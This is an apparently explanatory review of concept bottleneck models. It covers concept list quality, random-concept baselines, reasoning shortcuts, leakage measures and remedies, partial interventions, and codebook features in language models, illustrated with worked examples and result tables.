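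Even after filtering, the lists contain some strange entries. The 2025 preprint of *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* collects examples from published bird vocabularies, including "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "a loud caw". The last two come from the list that Srivastava and colleagues had checked with their detector. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that general lists not written for the task give accuracy 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher than lists from language models, across four image models. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) notes that machine-written lists may predict the answer too poorly, which has led some developers to add unnamed components to recover accuracy.

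In the journal version of the paper with the odd bird concepts, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) tested labelling separately from writing the concept list. They gave every method the same human-written list and compared the machine labels with human ones. On birds, when the detector marked a concept as present, it was right 97% of the time, and it found 90% of the concepts present. On computer-rendered shapes, it was right only 18% of the time. The concepts there were simple colours and shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the rendered images looked too unlike the photographs such models train on.

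They then trained concept models on each kind of label. The table gives F1 scores for the answers, where 1 is perfect. For the concepts, it gives a score for how well the model ranks images that have a concept above images that lack it. The CLIP columns show results for Label-free CBM, and the detector columns show results for the method of Srivastava and colleagues.

| Images | Human labels: answers | Human labels: concepts | CLIP: answers | CLIP: concepts | Detector: answers | Detector: concepts |
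|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered shapes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Birds | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Several concept scores are below 0.5, the score random ranking would normally give on this kind of measure. That is odd for models that learned anything, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures. With CLIP labels, the answers were about as good as with human labels on all three data sets, but the concept scores were far worse.

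### Random words as concepts

Yan and colleagues used the bird photographs to test whether meaningless concepts can support right answers, as wrong ones can. They made each concept by drawing one to five words at random from the English vocabulary, used CLIP to score every photograph against every phrase, and trained a linear classifier on the scores. With 512 random phrases, the classifier did as well as one that used bird attributes written by GPT-3. Using 256 made little difference, but with 64 the random phrases did much worse.

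Suppose an image model describes each picture by two numbers, a and b. A concept named "teapot" has the score a + b, and one named "Tuesday" has the score a − b. Half the sum of the scores is a, and half their difference is b, so the predictor can recover everything the image model supplied, whatever the concepts are called.

Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. Let the image model produce d numbers, let each of k concept scores be a random weighted sum of them, and let w be the weights of any linear classifier that works on the original numbers. A linear predictor that sees only the concept scores can imitate that classifier with an average squared error of at most

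λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where λ_max is the variance of the image model's output in the direction in which it varies most. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added, and the error is zero once there are as many concepts as numbers.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) shows that several popular designs are open to this problem because their encoder and predictor are both linear, and two linear steps amount to one. Such a model classified 100 kinds of object with more than 85% accuracy when its concepts were random strings of letters, and did equally well with vocabulary from Roman law. Putting a non-linear step inside the encoder made accuracy depend on the concepts. This design reached 85.5% with relevant concepts and about 25 points less with random strings, but that was still roughly 60%, where guessing would give 1%.

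These experiments show that accurate answers are not evidence that the concept names are right. They do not prove that the names are always meaningless. Koh and colleagues trained their concepts on human labels and could check them against more. Tapli and colleagues suggest testing the list before training, by measuring how strongly each image's matches are concentrated on a few of its top hundred concepts. Their measure is an entropy, which is lower when the matches are more concentrated and has a maximum of about 4.61. On the set of 100 objects, it was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.57 for random strings. On the birds, the gap was much narrower, with 4.31 for the human attributes and 4.55 for random strings, so the test may be of little use for lists that cover closely related classes.

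Srivastava and colleagues recommend allowing each class only about five concepts. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, this limit reduced a random concept layer to 18% accuracy, while their own model kept 60%. The limit is less reliable when the image model has already learned the task. With an image model trained on the bird species being classified, a random layer under the same limit scored 68.9%, compared with 53.5% for Label-free CBM and 75.8% for Srivastava and colleagues' model.

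Limiting the number of concepts during training also makes the displayed explanation more accurate. Interfaces often list the five concepts that contributed most to a decision, even if the model uses hundreds. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class, 49% of Label-free CBM's decisions about birds changed. The same deletion changed 98% of decisions for the method that Yan and colleagues had proposed as a more concise alternative, and 0.12% for the model trained under the limit.

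### Right answers from concepts that mean something else

A reasoning shortcut is a case of shifted meaning in which a model reaches the right answers through concepts whose meanings do not match their names. It can happen even when every concept is hard and the predictor is a correct, fixed rule. For example, a model might receive pictures of two handwritten digits. Its encoder assigns a whole number to each picture, and its predictor adds the numbers. Training supplies the correct sums but not the digits, and every training pair combines a 2 or a 3 with a 4 or a 5.

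Suppose the encoder learns to label a picture of a 2 as 3, a 3 as 4, a 4 as 3, and a 5 as 4.

| Digits in the pictures | Correct sum | Encoder's output | Model's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| 2 and 5 | 7 | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 (not in training) | 5 | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| 4 and 5 (not in training) | 9 | 3 and 4 | 7 |

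The model gives the correct sum for all four kinds of training pair, even though its encoder misreads every digit. In each pair, the encoder reads one digit as one too high and the other as one too low, so the errors cancel. The fault appears only with new pairs or when someone changes a concept. For example, if a user sees the pair 2 and 4 and correctly changes the first concept from 3 to 2, the model's answer changes from 6, which was right, to 5.

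More training on the same kinds of pair will not help, because the training error is already zero. Adding pairs of 2s would help, because their sum is 4 and the encoder would have to output 2 for each. The other sums would then determine the remaining digits. Labeling the individual digits would also work.

Debole and colleagues note that training a model only on the right answers, without concept labels, may leave its learned concepts far from their intended meaning. Their results fit this but can't confirm it, because leakage also produces good answers from bad concepts. They found a good deal of leakage in the CLIP-labelled model of rendered shapes.

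The bird models show that concept labels can encourage a shift in what a concept means. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote. Saralajew and colleagues found that these shared labels agree with what people recorded for the individual photographs only about 82% of the time, partly because a leg or a tail is often out of view. Yet a standard concept model matched the shared labels 94.8% of the time. To do so, it had to use cues to the species to infer attributes that the photograph does not show. "Black tail" then comes to mean something closer to "resembles a species that usually has a black tail".

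Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept score from a single small patch of the image, so they could see which part of the bird the score depended on. Under the shared labels, the patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, and the model mostly used the head to predict body, wing and tail attributes. The head is enough to identify many species, and under shared labels the species determines every attribute. When the model was trained on labels for individual photographs, the patch was in the right place for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts, but still only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts. The researchers tested one unusual design and did not test interventions, but they point out that a person who examines the beak and corrects its score would be changing a number that the predictor has learned to use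 as evidence about the whole species.

### The remaining gap in accuracy

The accuracy lost by adding a concept layer now depends largely on the underlying image model. Tapli and colleagues compared their concept models with unrestricted linear classifiers on the same image features. With ResNet-50, an older image model, the concept model scored 85.5% against 91.3% on 100 kinds of object, and 35.4% against 47.3% on 365 kinds of scene. With Perception Encoder, a more recent image model, the gap on the objects narrowed to 96.1% against 96.6%. Their method includes training the concept model to imitate the unrestricted one, and they acknowledge that the result still needs checking for leakage. Random strings can also do well, so we can infer little about the names from a small gap.

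A restricted model can also outperform an unrestricted one. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The unrestricted network's error was 62.7%, against 48.2% for the joint concept model. Many species share an attribute such as a red wing, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds in training and the encoder is less likely to associate it with any one of them. On the X-rays, the sequential model matched the unrestricted network with only about a quarter of the training data.

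Most concept bottleneck models classify images, although researchers have built some that classify text. Building one that writes text is harder, because no list of concepts is likely to cover everything needed to predict the next word of any sentence. This is why the language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* has an "unknown" part. Koh and colleagues had considered a similar side channel for images, but noted that if it also carries information about a concept, correcting that concept's score no longer removes the old value's influence on the answer.

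## Concept scores that carry more than their names say

When the words "low" and "high" replaced the values 1 to 8, one answer in eight was wrong, because "low" covered both 4 and smaller values, which the task treats differently from 4. Suppose a concept bottleneck model gets the same task, with "high" as its only concept, and its encoder gives that concept a graded score.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
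|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "high"? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Score for "high" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Is it at least 4? | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so a test against the concept's labels will show perfect accuracy. But the predictor can answer "yes" whenever the score is above 0.35 and be right for all eight values. The score supplies the 0.406 bits that the two words lost. If engineers replace it with a 0 or 1, the predictor again can't distinguish 4 from 1, 2 and 3, and accuracy returns to 87.5%.

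A user's correction does the same damage. Someone who sees that the value 4 is not high may replace its score of 0.4 for "high" with 0. The new score is correct, but it changes the model's answer from right to wrong.

The encoder can leak in this way without being trained to. An encoder that learns only to tell high values from low ones will usually be less certain near the boundary, so it will give 4 a higher score than 1. The predictor then only has to learn where to set its threshold.

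Researchers described the problem in 2021, a year after Koh and colleagues named the design. As Espinosa Zarlenga recounts, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, by Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, examined which parts of an image each concept score depended on. It showed that a score can be accurate even when it depends on features outside its concept. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, by Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, showed that a predictor can use graded scores to get information about other concepts or about the answer. Margeloiu's group got the best results from independent training, according to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026).

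Hard values reduce leakage but do not always remove it. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, report that Mahinpei's group found less leakage with hard values, but still some. In the eight-value example, joint training could teach a hard encoder to score 4 as "high". The concept would then be wrong for one value in eight, but the answer would always be right. Parisini and colleagues write that hard models cannot leak, but they call a model hard only if its encoder and predictor train independently, so that errors in the answer never change the encoder.

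### Measuring the extra information

Parisini and colleagues distinguish concepts-task leakage, which is extra information about the answer, from interconcept leakage, which is extra information about other concepts. They illustrate interconcept leakage with a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far the cancer has spread). The two tend to rise together but have separate definitions, so a "grade" score that partly reflects the stage could mislead doctors.

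Write cᵢ for the true value of a concept, ĉᵢ for the model's score and y for the right answer. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

Leakage is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the score removes, minus the share the true concept would remove. In the eight-value example, the graded score removes all 0.954 bits of uncertainty and the true concept removes 0.549 bits, so the leakage is (0.954 − 0.549) / 0.954, or about 0.425. A negative difference would mean the model had learned the concept badly, so the formula sets it to zero.

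Interconcept leakage compares two concepts in the same way:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Subtracting the second term accounts for concepts that actually occur together. Averaging the scores over concepts gives one figure for the whole model, and averaging them over pairs gives another.

To show that ordinary accuracy can miss leakage, the researchers picked pairs of jointly trained models that looked equally good. They used the three synthetic data sets in which a formula computes the answer from the concepts. The last column gives the penalty, which is the accuracy of a predictor trained on true concept values minus the model's accuracy once true values replace all its concept scores. As before, λ is the weight on concept errors in training.

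| Data set | Kind of score | λ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probability | 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | unbounded | 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | unbounded | 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | unbounded | 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | probability | 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | probability | 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

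The last model got almost every concept and answer right, but its accuracy fell to about 33% when it received the true concept values instead of its own scores. In every pair, the leakage scores correctly distinguished the model with the penalty from the one without it.

Across 60 or 70 models per data set, the correlation with the penalty ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 for concepts-task leakage and from 0.48 to 0.86 for interconcept leakage. For the Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure that uses small networks trained to predict each concept from the scores for the others, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.82. The new measures did worse on the versions of the data in which the true concepts were correlated, as real concepts usually are. On one of those versions, even the correlation for concepts-task leakage narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). These data sets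 also have only three to six concepts each.

Makonnen and colleagues propose a different measure, I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the scores together give about the answer once someone knows all the true concepts. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compare how well the two predict the answer. The measure equals 0.406 bits in the eight-value example. Unlike concepts-task leakage, it does not rise when one score only repeats information from another concept on the list. In simulations, the estimates generally fell as the researchers reduced the true leakage, but a few were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity.

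Almudévar's measure from earlier, I(Z; X | C), counts everything a component reveals about the input beyond its concept. In the example this is 2 bits, because the score identifies the input exactly, which takes 3 bits, and the concept accounts for only 1 of those. Most of the 2 bits are irrelevant to the task, so two people using different measures could correctly report quite different amounts of leakage for the same model.

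A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.0017 for an energy-based one, in a single training run of each. The energy-based model's leakage is so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concept scores.

### Why scores pick up extra information

The most direct cause of leakage is weak concept supervision, meaning a low λ. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as they raised λ, but levelled off above zero. At very high λ, leakage rose again on 3dshapes in the models with probability scores, and on TabularToy only three in five training runs with λ at 10, 20 or 50 reached a task accuracy above 90%.

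An unbounded score can also hold far more information than the one bit a yes/no concept needs. On every data set, models with unbounded scores had a higher minimum leakage than models with probabilities.

Missing concepts have a similar effect, because the model can do better on the task by putting the missing information into the scores it has. This happens in the eight-value example, where the list has no concept for "exactly 4". When the researchers removed about a third of the concepts, leakage rose in eight of nine comparisons.

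Leakage can occur even with a complete list of concepts if the predictor is too simple for the task. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is present. No linear predictor can get all four cases right from the true values, but one can with graded scores. The predictor below adds the two scores and answers "yes" if the sum is above 1.3.

| Present | Right answer | Scores for A and B | Sum | Answer from scores | Answer from true values |
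|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | 0.0 and 0.0 | 0.0 | no | no |
| A only | yes | 1.0 and 0.4 | 1.4 | yes | no |
| B only | yes | 0.4 and 1.0 | 1.4 | yes | no |
| both | no | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | no | yes |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the model is always right. If a user replaces the scores with the true values, the model is right only when neither concept is present. The encoder computes how A and B combine, and the readable linear weights don't show that computation.

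In the experiments, a predictor that was too simple raised leakage in seven of nine comparisons. It also gave models with graded scores a large advantage over hard models. On the non-linear version of 3dshapes, with fairly strong concept supervision, models with graded scores reached 99.8% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for hard models. With the same supervision but some concepts missing, the figures were 67.5% and 65.3%, so leakage did very little to make up for the missing concepts.

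Parisini and colleagues therefore advise developers to first train several predictors on the true concept values. If a flexible predictor succeeds where a linear one fails, the linear predictor is the problem. If none succeeds, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. If nobody can label the missing concepts, Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model.

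### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga and several colleagues introduced concept embedding models in 2022 to avoid having to choose between accuracy and readable concepts. For each image and each concept, such a model computes two vectors (lists of numbers), one for the concept being present and one for its being absent. It also computes a probability p that the concept is present. The predictor receives the mixture

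p × (vector for present) + (1 − p) × (vector for absent)

A user corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which leaves only one of the vectors. Training includes random corrections so that the model responds well to them.

The concept label directly constrains only p. The model computes both vectors from the image, and they can contain anything else that helps with the answer. In the eight-value example, the "not high" vector could contain the input value. If a user set p to 0 for the value 4, the model would pass on a vector that still contains a 4, and the answer would stay right. Concept embedding models can therefore respond well to corrections while leaking heavily, and Parisini and colleagues warn against using corrections to test them for leakage.

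They trained such models on the three synthetic data sets, varying λ and the rate of random correction. If a vector held only its yes/no concept, the vectors for different images would form two groups. At every setting tested, these groups also divided according to the right answer. Raising λ removed extra information from the probabilities but made the vectors hold more information about other concepts. The designers' own experiments on bird photographs also suggest that the vectors hold extra information, since up to 90% of the concepts could be removed with almost no effect on accuracy.

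On TabularToy, the researchers also found what they call alignment leakage, in which the vector for a concept's correct value held more information about the answer than the vector for its incorrect value. Correcting the concept's value can then improve the answer because it selects the more informative vector, whether or not the concept itself matters.

In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, Parisini and colleagues wrote that concept embedding models leak "regardless of the hyperparameter choice". In the 2026 journal version, they call these models a case study and describe their concepts-task leakage as "present by design". The newer wording fits the evidence better, because experiments on three synthetic data sets cannot cover every setting, but raising λ still does not directly limit what the vectors contain. The design does not determine how much they leak in practice, which varies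 a good deal between data sets.

### Adding the missing bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues see the same basic flaw in ordinary concept bottleneck models, because training never rewards a component for discarding information.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty for any difference between a component and the value one would expect from its true concept alone. For a yes/no concept the penalty is proportional to

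γ (z − t)²

where z is the encoder's output for the component, t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the strength. In the eight-value example, this would pull the scores for 1, 2, 3 and 4 towards a single number. The model also adds random noise to each component, which blurs any small differences that remain.

To test this, the researchers left some properties of the images off the concept list. They then measured what percentage of the uncertainty about those properties the components removed beyond what the listed concepts removed. Each table cell gives that percentage, followed by task accuracy.

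| Images | Standard model | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1 / 99.9 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (rendered scenes) | 18.1 / 100.0 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
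| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.0 / 90.6 | 0.9 / 90.1 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling at most from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds. Almudévar and colleagues therefore see the lower task accuracy as a sign that the model relies less on unlisted information. This is convincing on the first two data sets, where the listed concepts have little to do with the answer, so the standard model can only have scored so well through leakage. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed very little leakage. Concept embedding models did not consistently leak more than standard ones in these tests. They scored 43.2% on MPI3D, but 15.8% on Shapes3D and 3.9% on the birds.

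The measure covers only the properties the researchers chose to track. In Shapes3D, the task was to name an object's shape, the listed concepts were its colour and size, and the tracked properties were the colours of the floor and walls. With the weak penalty, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly. Two designs that impose a bottleneck after the components named only about 30% of shapes correctly. The weakly penalised model's components must have contained information about shape, which the measure did not track.

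Galliamov and colleagues report a method that reduces the extra information in concept scores while raising accuracy. It penalises the total information that the concept layer holds about the input, but rewards information about the answer. On the bird data, it raised the accuracy of a jointly trained model with graded scores from 70.8% to 72.7% and lowered the model's Oracle Impurity Score from 4.69 to about 2. On aPY, a varied set of photographs, it raised accuracy from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%.

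These results do not show that a developer can remove leakage without losing accuracy. Galliamov's group counts information as leakage only if it is spurious or irrelevant to the task. In the eight-value example, their method would on balance reward the extra 0.406 bits in the score for "high", because those bits help with the answer. The Oracle Impurity Score measures information about other concepts, so it can miss this kind of leakage too. Galliamov and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that ordinary concept bottleneck models held less information about the input than the versions trained with their penalty. The accuracy gains may well be real, but they probably do not come from making each score contain only its concept.

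### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because concept lists are usually incomplete. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the extra information covers what the list leaves out. Localisation means that correcting a concept changes the part of the representation that holds the concept's information about the answer.

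The clearest way to meet both is to add a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that passes from the encoder to the predictor alongside the concept scores. Mahinpei's group called such a model a hybrid. In the eight-value example, the side channel could be a single number that is 1 for the value 4 and 0 otherwise. If a user set "high" to 0 for the value 4, the answer would still be right, because the correction doesn't change the side channel.

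Ordinary joint training does not reliably produce this arrangement, because of the problem that Koh and colleagues noted: the side channel can also carry the listed concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

L_int = average of −log P(y | true concepts C, side channel R)

It measures the error in the answer after true values have replaced all the concept scores. For the best possible predictor it equals

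H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data fix the first term on the right, so the only way to reduce the loss further is to increase I(Y; R | C), the information the side channel carries about Y that the concepts leave out. This argument addresses sufficiency. For localisation, he hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the true concepts is simpler than encoding them a second time.

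He tested this on the bird photographs with 22 of the usual 112 attributes. A hybrid with 500 unnamed numbers, trained with the new term, identified 73.31% of the birds, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained model without a side channel. Their concept scores were about equally good, at 93.65% and 93.90% on a ranking measure where guessing gives 50%. The hybrid's accuracy also rose as simulated users corrected its concepts. He also applied the term to a network with no separate training on concept labels, and correcting 22 of its neurons then improved its answers.

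These experiments show that leakage does not always make corrections useless, but the benefit depends on where the extra information is. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes, the new term made jointly trained models without a side channel more accurate than independent ones, but their accuracy dropped when users began to correct them. As in the eight-value example, the corrections overwrote the scores that held the extra information.

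His case that leaky models remain interpretable is weaker. He compared the predictors' five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of the five with the independent model, while two independent models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45. Without the new term, the overlap was 2.01. This is good evidence that the hybrid's predictor gives the listed concepts much the same importance as the independent model's does. But 500 smaller weights can have a large combined effect, and the hybrid's extra 26 points of accuracy come from information that isn't in the list.

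Critics object that a user who sees only the concept scores cannot reconstruct how a leaky model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That reply confuses whether the concepts determine the correct answer with whether they determine the model's answer. With a strict bottleneck, 22 attributes may not determine a bird's species, but they do determine the model's answer. In the hybrid they don't, because the answer also depends on 500 unlabelled numbers. Someone who mainly wants accurate answers and useful corrections may reasonably prefer the hybrid, but someone checking whether a model relies on forbidden evidence would still have to examine those numbers.

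He also leaves two criticisms of leakage largely untested. Leakage may make corrections unreliable when the data change, as he and several colleagues argued in 2025, and it may help a model learn accidental associations. He accepts both as legitimate concerns, but regards accidental associations as a problem for neural networks in general.

### When users correct only some concepts

The new training term covers the case in which a user corrects every concept. In practice, a doctor might correct two out of a hundred. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when only some concepts are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga also worked on this paper, as did Banerji, who helped develop the leakage scores.

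They first proved that a correction can do unlimited harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. In their construction, the right answer is C + bU, where C is a listed concept, U is an unlisted one and b is greater than 1. Each concept is either 0 or 1. The side channel records only whether U matches the model's prediction for C, so the predictor needs that prediction to work out U.

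If b = 10, C = 1 and U = 0, the right answer is 1. If the encoder wrongly predicts C = 0, the side channel records a match, so the predictor infers that U is 0 and outputs 0, which is wrong by 1. When a user corrects C to 1, the side channel still records a match. The predictor now infers that U is 1 and outputs 11, so correcting the concept has increased the error from 1 to 10.

Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that his two conditions could not guarantee useful corrections, because a correction's usefulness also depends on how the predictor uses the information. The proof shows how badly corrections can go, but its side channel is contrived, so Verghese and colleagues also tested trained models. They made 80 lists of 50 bird attributes, trained hybrids on each list, and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders.

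Correcting all 50 attributes increased the average loss (the error that training minimises) by 0.0198 without the new term and reduced it by 0.0019 with the term. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before the first correction. Harm was generally greater for lists that left out more of the information needed for the task.

The researchers then added a second penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the worst increase in loss during the corrections fell from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78%.

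An order counts as harmful however small the increase, so the 91.2% measures how common the harm is, not how serious. The average worst increase, 0.0054, is modest, but an average over many birds can hide larger errors on a few. The simulated users never made mistakes and chose concepts at random, whereas a doctor would more likely start with the concept that looks most wrong. Verghese and colleagues leave the effect of such choices to future work.

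## Rounding hidden vectors to the nearest code or word

A graded concept score can leak because it can carry much more information than the yes or no its name implies. Vector quantisation removes most of that extra capacity. It finds the vector nearest to an activation in a stored list, called a codebook, and passes on only that vector's position in the list. The stored vectors, called codes, are learned during training, so they start without names, and people have to work out afterwards what each one stands for.

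### Three codes in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the codebook holds code 1 at (0, 0), code 2 at (4, 0) and code 3 at (0, 4). The nearest code to the activation (3, 1) is code 2, at a squared distance of (3 − 4)² + (1 − 0)² = 2, so the system passes on the index 2. The next stage looks up code 2 and uses (4, 0) in place of (3, 1), which leaves a squared error of 2.

| Activation | Squared distance to code 1 | To code 2 | To code 3 | Index passed on | Squared error |
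|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 10 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| (5, −1) | 26 | 2 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| (1.9, 1) | 4.61 | 5.41 | 12.61 | 1 | 4.61 |
| (2.1, 1) | 5.41 | 4.61 | 13.41 | 2 | 4.61 |

The average squared error is about 3.3. Rounding hides the difference between the first two activations, which are 2.8 units apart, because the next stage receives the same vector for both. It also exaggerates the difference between the last two. They are only 0.2 units apart but fall on opposite sides of the boundary between codes 1 and 2, so the next stage receives vectors that are 4 units apart.

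Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, cut each activation into segments and round each segment separately. With 1,000 codes and four segments, this gives a trillion (1,000⁴) possible combinations without having to store a vector for each. During training, one penalty pulls the chosen code towards the segment, and another pulls the segment towards the code. Liu and colleagues also prove that a smaller set of combinations gives a better guarantee that performance on training data will carry over to new data. A coarse codebook can therefore help a model if the codes still keep the information the task needs.

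### The lowest possible error

An index into a list of K codes carries at most log₂ K bits, so the three codes above carry at most 1.58. Rate–distortion theory turns this limit into a minimum error. Suppose an activation consists of d independent numbers, each following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance σ². If R bits describe the whole activation, the average squared error per number is at least

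D = σ² 2^(−2R/d)

Substituting R = log₂ K gives D = σ² K^(−2/d). With 1,024 codes, R is 10 bits, and the minimum error is about a millionth of the variance for an activation with one number, 25% for one with ten, and 87% for one with 100. Halving the error takes 2^(d/2) times as many codes, which is 32 times as many for ten numbers and about 10¹⁵ times as many for 100.

Real codebooks usually do worse than this minimum. The median split from the discussion of binning is a codebook with two codes, and at best it leaves an error of 36% of the variance, while the minimum for one bit is 25%. Getting closer to 25% would require encoding many values together. But a Gaussian is the hardest distribution to compress for a given variance, and the numbers in real activations often depend on one another, so a codebook may do much better than the formula suggests. The formula also treats all errors as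 equally important, and a network may not need most of what the rounding removes.

### Codebooks inside language models

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) tested how much information a language model can lose and still work. They gave each attention head (a component that brings in information from other tokens) its own codebook of 10,000 codes. For every token, the model picked the eight codes most similar in direction to the head's output and replaced that output with their sum. Their largest model had 410 million parameters, which is small by today's standards.

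Each chosen code has a fixed strength, and the codes not chosen contribute nothing. By contrast, when an activation is described as a sum of many features with varying strengths, faint features could carry information that a reader overlooks. Each head chooses eight codes from 10,000, which conveys at most 91 bits. The 16 heads in a layer therefore convey at most 1,456 bits per token, compared with 16,384 bits for the layer's 1,024 numbers at 16-bit precision.

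Tamkin and colleagues trained the models further on Wikipedia articles to adapt them to the codebooks. The table gives the percentage of next tokens each model predicted correctly. Feedforward blocks are the other main component of a transformer layer.

| Parameters | Where the codebooks are | Codes kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | none | – | 50.52% |
| 410 million | attention heads | 8 | 46.68% |
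| 410 million | attention heads | 64 | 48.44% |
| 410 million | feedforward blocks | 100 | 42.47% |
| 160 million | none | – | 46.75% |

With eight codes per head, the model performed about the same as an ordinary model well under half its size. When the researchers froze the original network and trained only the codebooks, accuracy fell to 31%. The codes therefore describe a network that was trained with them, and would describe the original network much less accurately.

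The researchers first tested whether the codes meant anything on an artificial task with a known answer. A simple machine moved between 100 numbered states, and a small transformer learned to predict the digits of the next state. Some codes responded to a single state. On average, 97.1% of a code's responses were to the right state, compared with 70.5% for the best matching neuron. Replacing one state's codes with another's also moved the model's predictions towards the new state. But these results came from the version that kept only one code per codebook. Making the model more readable in this way cut the share of its generated moves that followed the machine's rules from 96.8% to 63.7%, though its accuracy on single digits fell only from 46.4% to 45.3%.

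In the later layers, several states often shared a code. Those states tended to have similar continuations, so the network was merging inputs whose differences mattered less for its prediction.

The codes in the language models were harder to assess. Some responded to months, years or names beginning with B, and their average precision was more than 30 percentage points above that of the best neurons. However, the researchers chose codes that looked interpretable and then wrote the tests for them, which they acknowledge may favour the codes. A code for fighting could respond to "the" but not to the word "quarrel" next to it. The 410-million-parameter model has 384 attention heads with eight codes each, so a complete description of one token contains 3,072 codes.

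Steering by replacing all eight codes in certain heads with a football code raised the share of texts about football from 7.5% to 95%, and the same method raised the share about video games from 2.5% to 75%. The scoring was crude, though, because any text containing words such as "player" or "league" counted as being about football, and any text containing "game" counted as being about video games.

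A model can still combine codes of fixed strength to mean something else. Years earlier, Kaiser and Bengio (2018), in *Discrete Autoencoders for Sequence Models*, had compressed text into codes and found that the phrase a code produced could depend on the codes before it. When they built each code from only its own eight characters, the same codes produced "gallery" in different sentences. These codes were easier to read, but the model used only 35% of their bits, compared with 59% in a context-dependent version that also compressed the text more.

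More recent codes also depend on context. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), the word "entertainment" gets one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one. The first code occurs in negative reviews 91% of the time, and the second in positive reviews 97% of the time. Labeling both codes "entertainment" would hide this difference in sentiment.

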